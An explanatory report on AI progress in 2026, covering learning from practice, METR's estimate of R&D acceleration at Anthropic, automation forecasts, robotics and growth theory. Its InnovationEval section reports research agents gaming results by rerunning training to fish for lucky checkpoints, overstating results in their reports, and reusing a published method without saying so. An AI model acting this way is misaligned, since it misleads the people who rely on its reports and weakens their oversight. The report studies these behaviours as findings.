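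Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests this ability with a card-based board game of the same name. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies for it. An agent plays the opening part of the game ten times, keeping notes. Its score is the number of objectives it completes, out of 21, in the better of its last two plays. One play takes an experienced person two to four hours.

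The first results, in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026), showed almost no sign of learning, even over 30 plays. The agents were bad at avoiding fatigue, which makes a player lose cards and ends the day when the cards run out. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points of fatigue a round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The agents also tried few of the possible decks. A strategy guide by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, although a more detailed guide later helped more.

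By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives after ten plays than after two in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. In December, Ou reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten plays. Five months earlier, models had shown almost no learning.

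The human comparison comes from 13 people, whom the benchmark's creators recruited through their own contacts. Epoch AI measured each person's learning by comparing their last two plays with their first two, but measured an agent's learning by comparing its full run with a separate run of only two plays, in which it had to score immediately. The people knew that their early plays didn't count, so their gains may be overstated, and the gap between them and the agents may be smaller than it appears.

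But ten plays take a person 20 to 40 hours, about a week's work, and a new employee keeps learning for months. Epoch AI tried runs of 18 plays but dropped them in September because the extra plays made little difference. It has not reported whether the newest models would keep improving with more plays.

Agents also learned weakly in an experiment by Yingying Guo and colleagues, which Fukai (2026) describes in *Guo ら*. In the experiment, 32 students played 709 rounds of three competitive games. Most students moved from grabbing the largest immediate gain to planning ahead, and 29 of 32 improved on the measure for their game. Four kinds of agent built to improve themselves improved only briefly. They reflected on their play but could not turn the reflections into lasting changes in behaviour.

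Special memory software may not be the best way for agents to learn from earlier tasks. An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) summarises a benchmark that runs each series of tasks twice, with and without memory of the earlier tasks, and counts the difference in performance as learning. Agents that kept their earlier work in view did better than agents using products designed to give them a memory.

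The rate of improvement is more encouraging than current performance. EdgeBench has 134 tasks, each of which gives an agent at least 12 hours of work with detailed feedback. ByteDance Seed found that agents' learning speed on these tasks doubled about every three months across model generations.

However, all of these tests give the agent some feedback, and often a score. An agent learning on the job can pick up facts that no training text contains, but it can't learn whether a manager's reorganisation last year was a good idea. For that kind of work, it would face the same shortage of evidence that people do.

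### A lag or a ceiling?

Todd thinks these routes will be enough. The argument is that how easily work can be checked is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on hard-to-check tasks but take longer. This would be the constant-lag pattern, with a lag of a couple of years. Todd expects AI to become superhuman at many of these tasks after four more years of current trends, or sooner if AI research finds more efficient ways to learn.

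Creative writing is one of Todd's examples of skill spreading to work that is hard to check. About 20% of books in 2026 are more than a quarter AI-generated, and they earn about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI text to passages by authors such as Ursula Le Guin more than half the time. But books can sell because they are cheap and plentiful, and a short passage doesn't test whether a writer can sustain a novel.

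*three years of progress in 500 lines of code* offers better support for the idea that verifiability is a matter of degree. It tested 12 models released over three years on one task, reproducing a piece of research. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when results were graded only as useful or useless, but finer grading showed steady progress from years earlier. The earliest models got so little right that an automatic check would have given them no credit, and the task would have seemed impossible to verify. This evidence comes from a single task with a known result to reproduce.

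But performance on hard-to-check tasks might level off below what agents reach in software, in which case the lag couldn't be expressed as a number of months. Imperfect graders could cause this. A model might improve until its only remaining mistakes were ones its grader couldn't detect, and further training would not remove them.

Epoch AI's finding that the acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics suggests that the gap with other work probably widened after 2024. But it fits both a lag, in which other work follows later, and a ceiling, in which other work levels off at a lower level. Early scores can't distinguish the two either, because a curve with a low ceiling starts out much like one with a high ceiling. Suppose the best model scores 4% on a test and 16% eight months later, and scores follow an S-shaped logistic curve. With a ceiling of 100%, the score would be about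 47% after another eight months and 80% after sixteen. With a ceiling of 40%, it would be 32% and then 38%.

Testing each new model on a fixed set of hard-to-check tasks could show within a year or two whether AI's skill at such work is only lagging behind its skill at software or will stop improving below expert level. Developers would have to never see the tasks, and experts would have to mark the work without knowing who or what produced it. Todd's view implies that scores on these tasks will pass the expert level about two years after software scores did. If there is a ceiling, they will level off below expert level while software scores keep rising.

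LMCA may provide an early test of Todd's view. A plateau there would be a serious problem for that view, but success would not rule out a ceiling on harder tasks. LMCA is among the easiest of the hard-to-check tasks because it comes with experts' scores to compare against. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that benchmarks have to be quick to run and mark, so they are limited to clean, self-contained tasks. Scoring hiring and investment decisions two years after they were made would be a fairer but slower test.

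## Could automated AI research supply the missing skills?

Building better graders, making practice more realistic and getting agents to learn on the job are all problems in AI research. If AI speeds up that research, its skill at coding doesn't have to transfer directly to nursing or contract law. Developers could use that skill to invent methods for training models in those fields. This indirect route works only if AI speeds up research a good deal and research can supply the missing skills.

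### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training runs, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models, but Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

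METR measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models matter to this result because, as Mowshowitz points out, the public models' scores alone could also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace.

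The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when every developer's models were included. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make its later progress look faster.

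Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. They thought factors other than AI had mattered a lot in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

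Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes METR's reasons for crediting most of the acceleration to AI. The estimate of 2 is therefore the judgement of a small, well-informed team.

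The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks. If Anthropic's models had improved twice as fast at those tasks and no faster at anything else, the index could look much the same. METR's assessment is strong evidence for the first link in the chain, but it provides little direct evidence about the second.

### How much faster are the researchers working?

If progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the speedup. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on software efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while computing power still contributes one, software must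 contribute three, triple its usual amount. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three, partly because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

Software progress depends in turn on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, a simple model is

research effort = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, doubling research effort takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's final guess is that AI has made researchers about ten times as productive. The average answer in informal polls of Anthropic's staff was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

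That agreement is weak support, because staff voted with emoji reactions and people are poor judges of their own speed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites an Anthropic survey from April in which staff reported a speed-up of about 4 times. A METR study published in February had measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

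### Can agents do research without people?

Epoch AI tested this with InnovationEval, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Agents had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents tested, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had never seen it. Each got 3,000 hours on graphics processors (GPUs, the chips used to train AI) and no internet access.

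On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods. Epoch AI lowered the figure to 15% after adjusting for how much the agent's method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved none of the improvement. Both agents repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both then made their results look better than they were in their reports, so a person would have to check everything such an agent produced.

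The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, but they still didn't match SDPO. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding it, without saying so. Even when the agents had the right idea, they evidently struggled to carry it out.

InnovationEval compares agents with one published success, but many human projects fail, so a human team with 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched SDPO either. Still, the test is close to what the indirect route requires, because an agent has to find a new method and make it work.

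Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026), the test of research taste in which Claude Opus 5.5 beat human experts, had a more favourable result. But it measures a narrower skill, because the model doesn't have to run the experiments it designs. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip and 120 hours in total. Models and human experts had the same limits and used the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8.

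Opus 5.5's 2.3-fold advantage in using computing power, which Jaffe and Sherburn call its multiplier, has a wide 95% confidence interval, from 1.15 to 4.37, but an attempt cost only about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing power and compared only final scores, however, they found no acceleration, with scores doubling every 14.6 months since 2023. Models are reaching good results much sooner, but the quality of their best results is still rising at the old rate. Quality may matter more for the missing skills, because a method that researchers would have missed is more useful than one they would have found anyway.

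Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks with quick feedback. In AI research, as in other work, models seem weaker at tasks that are hard to check, such as judging research before any results come in. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and other researchers would agree on an estimated 77%. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose and rank 415 experiments. Their top choices were better than random picks, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the experiment the agent had written down first.

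This is consistent with METR's estimate, because people can work much faster with agents that would fail on their own. METR found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

### The feedback loop

A one-off doubling in the pace of research would bring the missing skills sooner. A much larger effect would need the improvement to feed on itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this feedback loop into three stages:

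1. Better models do more research labour.
2. More labour produces more total research effort.
3. More effort produces better models.

Davidson thinks METR's assessment is good evidence that better models add a lot of labour, weaker evidence that labour turns into effort, and even weaker evidence that effort turns into better models.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose computing power is fixed and AI does all the research, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the research done each month. Each doubling of the total research effort so far takes twice as much new work as the one before. If each doubling of effort also doubles software efficiency, the AI researchers can then do twice as much work a month, and the next doubling takes just as long. If efficiency more than doubles, the next doubling takes less time and progress accelerates.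 If efficiency less than doubles, the next doubling takes longer.

Let software efficiency be S = E^r, where E is cumulative effort and r is the number of software doublings that each doubling of effort yields. If r is above 1, the loop accelerates, and each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Software doublings per doubling of effort (r) | Time for the fifth software doubling | Time for all five (a 32-fold gain) |
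|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 months | 59 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.5 | 2.4 months | 20 months |

Early on, the three cases would be hard to tell apart. The second doubling takes about eight months with r at 0.7 and a little under five with r at 1.5, a difference that one good or bad idea could hide. Davidson thinks progress may or may not accelerate, but expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if it doesn't.

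### Where the loop could stall

Computing power is one limit, because researchers need it to test their ideas. In Cotra's formula, doubling labour while computing power stays the same multiplies research effort by only about 1.4. For progress to accelerate, each doubling of effort must then yield more than two doublings of software efficiency, instead of more than one.

Davidson replies that labour has already produced a roughly twofold speed-up without faster growth in computing power. If experiments were a hard limit, extra labour would have made almost no difference. Experiments could still become a limit later, once researchers have exhausted the gains from making better use of the same chips. The strength of Davidson's evidence also depends on how much labour the speed-up took. Cotra's figure of ten partly comes from assuming that labour and computing power matter equally, so it can't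 confirm that assumption. If AI had instead made researchers 30 times as productive, the same speed-up would suggest that computing power was already limiting them.

Better research taste and more efficient software would both ease the shortage. A model with a multiplier of 2 on TasteVal gets as much from one hour of experiments as the best expert gets from two. Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal trend into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The chance that better taste alone would make progress accelerate rose from 51% to 88%. They call this substitution naive because it assumes that the trend continues and that TasteVal represents research at the leading companies.

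More efficient software also reduces the computing power that many experiments need, but it doesn't help when an experiment has to use as much as the largest training runs. Some methods may show their value only at that scale, so even thousands of small experiments would never find them. Davidson takes this objection seriously, and the reply to it is weak. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR saw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, but Anthropic removed the details of the bottlenecks from the report. Developers also have to train a new model before they benefit from most software improvements. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in August, which made very fast acceleration less likely in its forecasts.

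The most important limit on the spread of AI skill to other work may be the need for data from the real world. Better algorithms can get more out of existing data. A method that learned as much from ten examples as today's methods learn from a thousand would let AI learn many occupations where examples are scarce. But no algorithm can work out how patients respond to a drug that nobody has taken. Suppose a skill needs two years of research and then two years of data collection. Making the research ten times as fast would cut the wait from four years to 2.2, and no further speed-up in research could bring it below two. AI might help people collect the data faster, but the collection would still have to happen in places like hospitals and factories.

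Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett go further and doubt that research is the main route. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, they argue that research contributes less to economic growth than people tend to assume. They add that researchers need many of the same skills as other workers, so AI that could fully automate research would already be able to do much of the economy's other work. Both have since co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for AI, which gives them a commercial interest in this view.

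Their point about skills suggests that the indirect route may be circular. If judging a project that lasts years is one of the missing skills, and research needs it too, then research can't be fully automated until AI has that skill, so full automation can't supply it. Partial automation avoids this problem, because people can provide the judgement while agents do the rest. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the large gains that partial automation could bring, and by November it estimated that they had arrived. At the same time, the best models still scored about zero on GDPx's finance and law tasks. So research at one company has sped up before AI could do most other work, contrary to the order Erdil and Barnett expected. Their claim about economic value could still be right, since better models add little to output until people use them.

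### When could AI do all of AI research?

Forecasts moved sharply after METR's assessment. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Expecting the two so close together in effect means expecting the indirect route to work within months.

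The group's earlier forecasts were for an easier milestone, the point at which a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date (with even chances of earlier or later) from late 2029 to mid-2028. A simpler METR model from early 2026, mentioned in the newsletter Natural20, gives a later date for automating nearly all research tasks. METR has also asked forecasters what faster AI research would lead to, in the pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

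| Issued | Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | METR's simpler model | AI can do 99% of AI research tasks | 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Companies prefer AI to all their human coders | Mid-2028 |
| 16 August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Same | November 2027 |
| 16 August 2026 | Halstead | Same | January 2029 |
| 16 August 2026 | Lifland | Same | January 2030 |
| 6 November 2026 | Cotra | Superintelligence, if the acceleration compounds | Within a year |
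| 10 November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly everything. Cotra calls the date a naive extrapolation, so it is what the trend would imply if it continued, not a considered forecast.

Lifland and colleagues compared several forecasting methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste gives July or September 2027. Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that AI already does gives late 2027. Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027.

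These dates are less independent than they look, because most of the methods use METR's report or Anthropic's own data. One of the full model's forecasts has also just turned out to be badly wrong. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had given under a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's report implies, and the group could not firmly establish why. If the true speed-up is closer to 1.3 times than 2 times, which METR says would not surprise it, the case for 2027 is much weaker.

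## How far could automation reach physical work?

An AI that could do every desk job would still leave a large part of the world's work to people. According to the International Labour Organization, about a quarter of the world's workers are in agriculture and nearly a quarter are in industry, which includes construction and mining. Many service jobs, such as nursing and cleaning, are physical too. In the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2023 survey of occupations, about 40% of employees worked in building, repair, factories, transport, food preparation, cleaning, farming or healthcare support. Agriculture and industry account for a smaller share of world output than of jobs, about 30% according to World Bank figures. These shares are only rough measures of physical work, because most jobs mix physical and mental tasks.

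### Why physical skill has lagged

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or intelligence tests, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so people do both with little conscious effort, while abstract reasoning is recent and feels difficult. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. The paradox describes which skills machines gained first, and doesn't imply that they can never gain the others.

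A more immediate problem is data. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) point out in *The Industrial Explosion* that documents and meeting notes record how people do office work, while data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. A video of a plumber shows where the hands go but not how hard they grip. To record grip force, developers often have a person operate the robot, so each hour of data takes at least an hour of someone's time.

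Trial and error is slow as well. If a robot takes two minutes to try folding a shirt, a million attempts would keep 100 robots busy day and night for two weeks, and a person or machine would have to unfold the shirt after each attempt. Simulated practice works well for walking but less well for cloth or wet surfaces, which are hard to simulate accurately. Mistakes are also more serious, because a robot can't undo dropping a patient the way a software agent can delete a bad program.

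Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that robot hardware is already good enough for physical work. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons later began operating with them. Amputees farm and weld with simple two-fingered hooks. Robots still lack competent control, but Binder expects any AI that can do every remote job to provide it.

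The history is good evidence about hardware but weaker evidence about AI. Driving a digger by remote control is a remote job, so an AI that could do every remote job could, by definition, drive a digger. But an AI trained on office work might still need a lot of physical practice to learn how.

### Driverless cars and robots in 2026

Self-driving cars are the most advanced case of AI doing varied physical work in public. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, had about 4,000 vehicles in 14 US cities in November 2026 and provided more than 500,000 trips a week, according to the business data company Sacra. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates that Waymo's cars drive about 6 million miles a week without a driver, which is roughly one in every 10,000 miles Americans drive.

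Two studies found that Waymo's robotaxis crash much less often than human drivers. Over more than 270 million miles, the company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The two studies count different kinds of crash, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

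Even so, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November. Three had driven into a closed construction zone, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt, but similar incidents in May had already led to one restriction, and Waymo's corrections had not solved the problem. The cars still rely on remote staff when they get stuck. A machine can be much safer than people on average and still fail in unusual situations that most people handle easily.

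Growth has been slower than Waymo planned. In its *2025 year in review* (2025), Waymo expected to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but its public figure has stayed at about half a million since March. Driverless miles rose by about 50% between the second quarter and late November. Some of the added miles may have been driven empty, since Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger.

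General-purpose robots are much less mature. In Google DeepMind's 2023 tests, its RT-2 model succeeded at 62% of tasks in situations not covered in its training, up from 32% for its predecessor. The tasks were mostly simple actions with objects on a table. Newer systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but a robot trained on many demonstrations of folding may still fail at a chore that nobody has demonstrated.

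Robot makers are nonetheless producing many more humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that they built about 16,000 in 2025. They shipped more than 38,000 in the first three quarters of 2026, according to a Counterpoint Research count in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Counts differ widely, however. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives a worldwide figure of 19,100, while *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports a Chinese industry body's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone.

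Sales of humanoid robots are so far a poor measure of their usefulness. Denain and Rivière wrote in April that most humanoids could not do much useful work and that people bought them mainly for research or marketing. Counterpoint found that sales growth in 2026 came mainly from shops, theme parks and other public places. Robot arms do a great deal of factory work and sell about 570,000 units a year, but at the recent pace their annual sales would take eight years to double.

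Price is less of an obstacle. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot doing $30-an-hour work around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. If it cost $100,000, worked at half a person's speed and ran 16 hours a day, it would take about 14 months, still an excellent investment. But the robot would have to do the job reliably, and current humanoids mostly can't.

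### The industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar expect the automation of physical work to start later than that of mental work but eventually to become very fast. They call this an industrial explosion. It would begin with AI directing human workers, who would wear cameras and microphones. The AI would advise them from moment to moment and use what it learned to reorganise whole factories.

By one estimate, AI guidance of human workers could alone raise physical output about tenfold. Better advice would make each worker about twice as productive, better organisation would triple output, and people who had lost office jobs would double the manual workforce. The estimate looks too high. The tripling is based on the gap between the best firms and average ones, and some of that gap reflects better equipment, which advice can't provide. A bakery, for example, can't bake ten times as much bread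 in the same ovens. But this stage needs no new robots, so it could begin early if workers accepted the monitoring it involves.

Robots would then take over more of the physical tasks until they could do every step of making more robots. A network of mines, power plants and factories would make the new robots, so no single robot would have to copy itself, and the number of human workers would no longer limit growth. Davidson and Hadshar also describe a last stage, in which machines far smaller than today's build things atom by atom, but this would require technology that nobody has built.

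One estimate of how fast robots could multiply is based on comparing what factories produce with what they cost. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. If all that value went into new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. With better management by AI, the estimated doubling time would be about a year, though the same source also gives a looser range of a few years. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

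Binder makes a more careful version of this calculation. Suppose $100 of machines and buildings produces $70 of goods a year after paying for materials and energy, and $10 of that replaces what wears out. If the other $60 goes into new machines and buildings, the stock grows at a rate of 0.6 a year and doubles in ln 2/0.6 years, or about 14 months. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, Binder solved the same problem for 398 US industries at once, including the robots and computers that would replace their workers. Allowing for costlier mining and construction delays, Binder estimated that output could double every 1.2 years using 2017 production methods, or about every 2.2 years if people consumed part of it.

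Today's economy could not switch to this pace immediately, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. *The AI industrial explosion, part 2* models the transition and finds that energy production, the slowest essential industry to expand, would take roughly four or five years to double, then about half as long to double again.

These calculations assume that AI and robots can already do all the work, so they can't show whether or when that will happen. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. Someone who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly objected that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

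### A worked example

Suppose the world has 5 million capable robots, each working around the clock and doing the work of four people. Replacing half of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers would take 450 million robots, which is 90 times as many, or about 6.5 doublings.

| Time for the number of robots to double | Time from 5 million to 450 million |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 years |
| 1 year | 6.5 years |
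| 2 years | 13 years |
| 6 years (the most recent doubling) | 39 years |

The pace could also increase as manufacturers gain experience. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, so they halve after about three doublings. If robots then took half as long to multiply, the one-year case would take about 4.6 years instead of 6.5.

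Building the first few million robots would also take time. Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if robots became very useful at the end of 2027, with people still running the factories. They think humanoid production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Even if all current production of these gears went to humanoids, it would be enough for only about 500,000 a year.

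### Materials, energy and building time

Metals seem unlikely to stop the expansion. Miners would have to dig poorer ore, and Binder estimates that copper and nickel mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne. But mining is only about 1% of output, so overall growth would slow very little.

Energy matters more, because the machines and buildings for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would lengthen the doubling time from about one year to nearly two, at today's costs. The robots themselves would need relatively little power. At one kilowatt each, 450 million of them would use about an eighth of the world's present electricity output. Most of the demand would come from the factories, metal plants and computers that support them.

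Construction delays slow growth because machines and buildings produce nothing until they are finished. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one or two years. In a simplified version of Binder's model, with the same delay for everything, the growth rate g satisfies

g × e^(g × delay) = growth rate without delays

Without delays, Binder's rate is about 0.79 a year if factories run as many hours as they could in a national emergency. A five-year delay would cut it to about 0.24, and output would double every 2.9 years. With a ten-year delay, output would double every 4.3 years, still growing about 17% a year. If people also consumed half of the output, growth in the ten-year case would be about 13%, under the lower threshold for explosive growth (15%) and less than half the higher one (30%). Slow building could therefore stretch an industrial explosion over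 decades, but wouldn't by itself bring growth back to today's rates.

Chips are a harder case because a leading-edge chip factory takes years to build and needs lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. A commenter on Binder's first post argued that chipmaking could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, but acknowledged that the model might hide a bottleneck inside a broader industry. The share is small partly because Binder assumes one AI server can replace more than a hundred workers. If robots needed a thousand times as much computing power, chips could slow growth considerably until the software became more efficient.

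Binder's growth rates also don't account for permits. A single state agency took Waymo off California's freeways. Binder replies that if one place forbids robots, production will move to another that allows them. That is plausible for a robot factory, but nurses and roofers have to work where their patients and customers are, and copper can only be mined where there are deposits. Some countries could therefore have automated factories long before others allow robots to nurse patients or repair roofs.

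## Why does growth theory allow very fast growth?

Binder estimates that an automated economy could double in little more than a year. Growth that fast would be unprecedented, but it doesn't contradict growth theory. Textbook models give similar numbers once machines can do all the work. Moll and Imas (2026) answer the question in their title, *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, with "Probably not", but they accept that "absolutely nothing" in standard theory limits growth to single digits.

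The usual starting point is a production function, a formula for how much an economy can make from what it has:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and computers) and L is labour. A is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of capital and labour. Economists usually treat it as a measure of the stock of ideas. The exponent a is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about a third in rich countries.

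Doubling both capital and labour doubles output, since a second identical factory with a second identical staff makes as much as the first. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by only 2^(1/3), or 1.26, and ten times the capital gives only 2.15 times the output, because the workers are already busy with the machines they have. But with ten times the capital, ten times as much wears out each year. If people save 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, capital stops growing when it is worth five years' output, because all saving then goes to replacing worn-out capital.

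Long-run growth per worker therefore has to come from ideas. If A grows at rate g, output per worker eventually grows at g/(1−a), because better ideas raise output and some of the extra output goes into more machines. If a is one third, 1.33% annual growth in A produces the familiar 2% annual growth in output per worker.

### When machines can do all the work

Labour holds growth back in this model because nobody can buy more of it by investing. A country can turn output into machines but not into adult workers. If machines could do everything workers do, that limit would disappear and the formula would become

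Y = A × K

Here A is the output from each unit of capital. Doubling capital now doubles output, however much capital there already is. With constant A, the economy grows at a steady rate:

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Binder's simple calculation of how fast machines and buildings could multiply is this formula with a saving rate of 100%. The table uses more ordinary saving rates and depreciation of 5%.

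| Saving rate | Output per unit of capital | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.33 | 3% |
| 40% | 0.33 | 8% |
| 25% | 1 | 20% |
| 40% | 1 | 35% |

The first row roughly describes a rich country today, where capital is worth about three years' output. Automating all of its work would leave it growing at 3%, about as fast as the world economy does now. Explosive growth therefore requires capital to become more productive as well, and the table shows that this matters more than extra saving.

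Cheap AI workers could make capital more productive. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that the computing power to match one worker would cost about $15,000 if software were as efficient as the brain. This is based on the price of chips and an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 computations a second. The United States has about $420,000 of capital for each worker, so adding many AI workers to the existing machines would be profitable at about $15,000 each. In the paper's model, growth reaches 30% when people save 20% of output, which implies that each unit of capital produces about 1.5 units of output.

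The result depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. If matching a person took ten times as much computing, each AI worker would cost $150,000 and the same model would give output of about 0.3 per unit of capital. After 5% depreciation, growth would be about 1%. The price of computing has been halving roughly every two and a half years. If that continued, it would fall tenfold in about eight years. But the calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and it assumes that buying chips for hundreds of millions of AI workers would not raise chip prices.

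Another objection is that the extra output from AI workers may not be worth much to people. When a country's population doubles, output can double without anyone becoming richer, because the new people consume the extra output. AI workers don't eat or rent flats, so what they produce has to be valuable to the existing population, who may want better things rather than more of the same. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this objection, but reply that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology. That leaves room for a lot of growth, but not for indefinite growth.

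The saving rates in the table are more plausible, since some East Asian countries have saved 40% of output. But nobody knows whether people would save that much while becoming richer every year. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, note that automation would raise the return on saving but could move income between people who save a lot and people who save little. They find that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh the present against the future, saving can't fall fast enough to stop growth from accelerating if machines keep improving.

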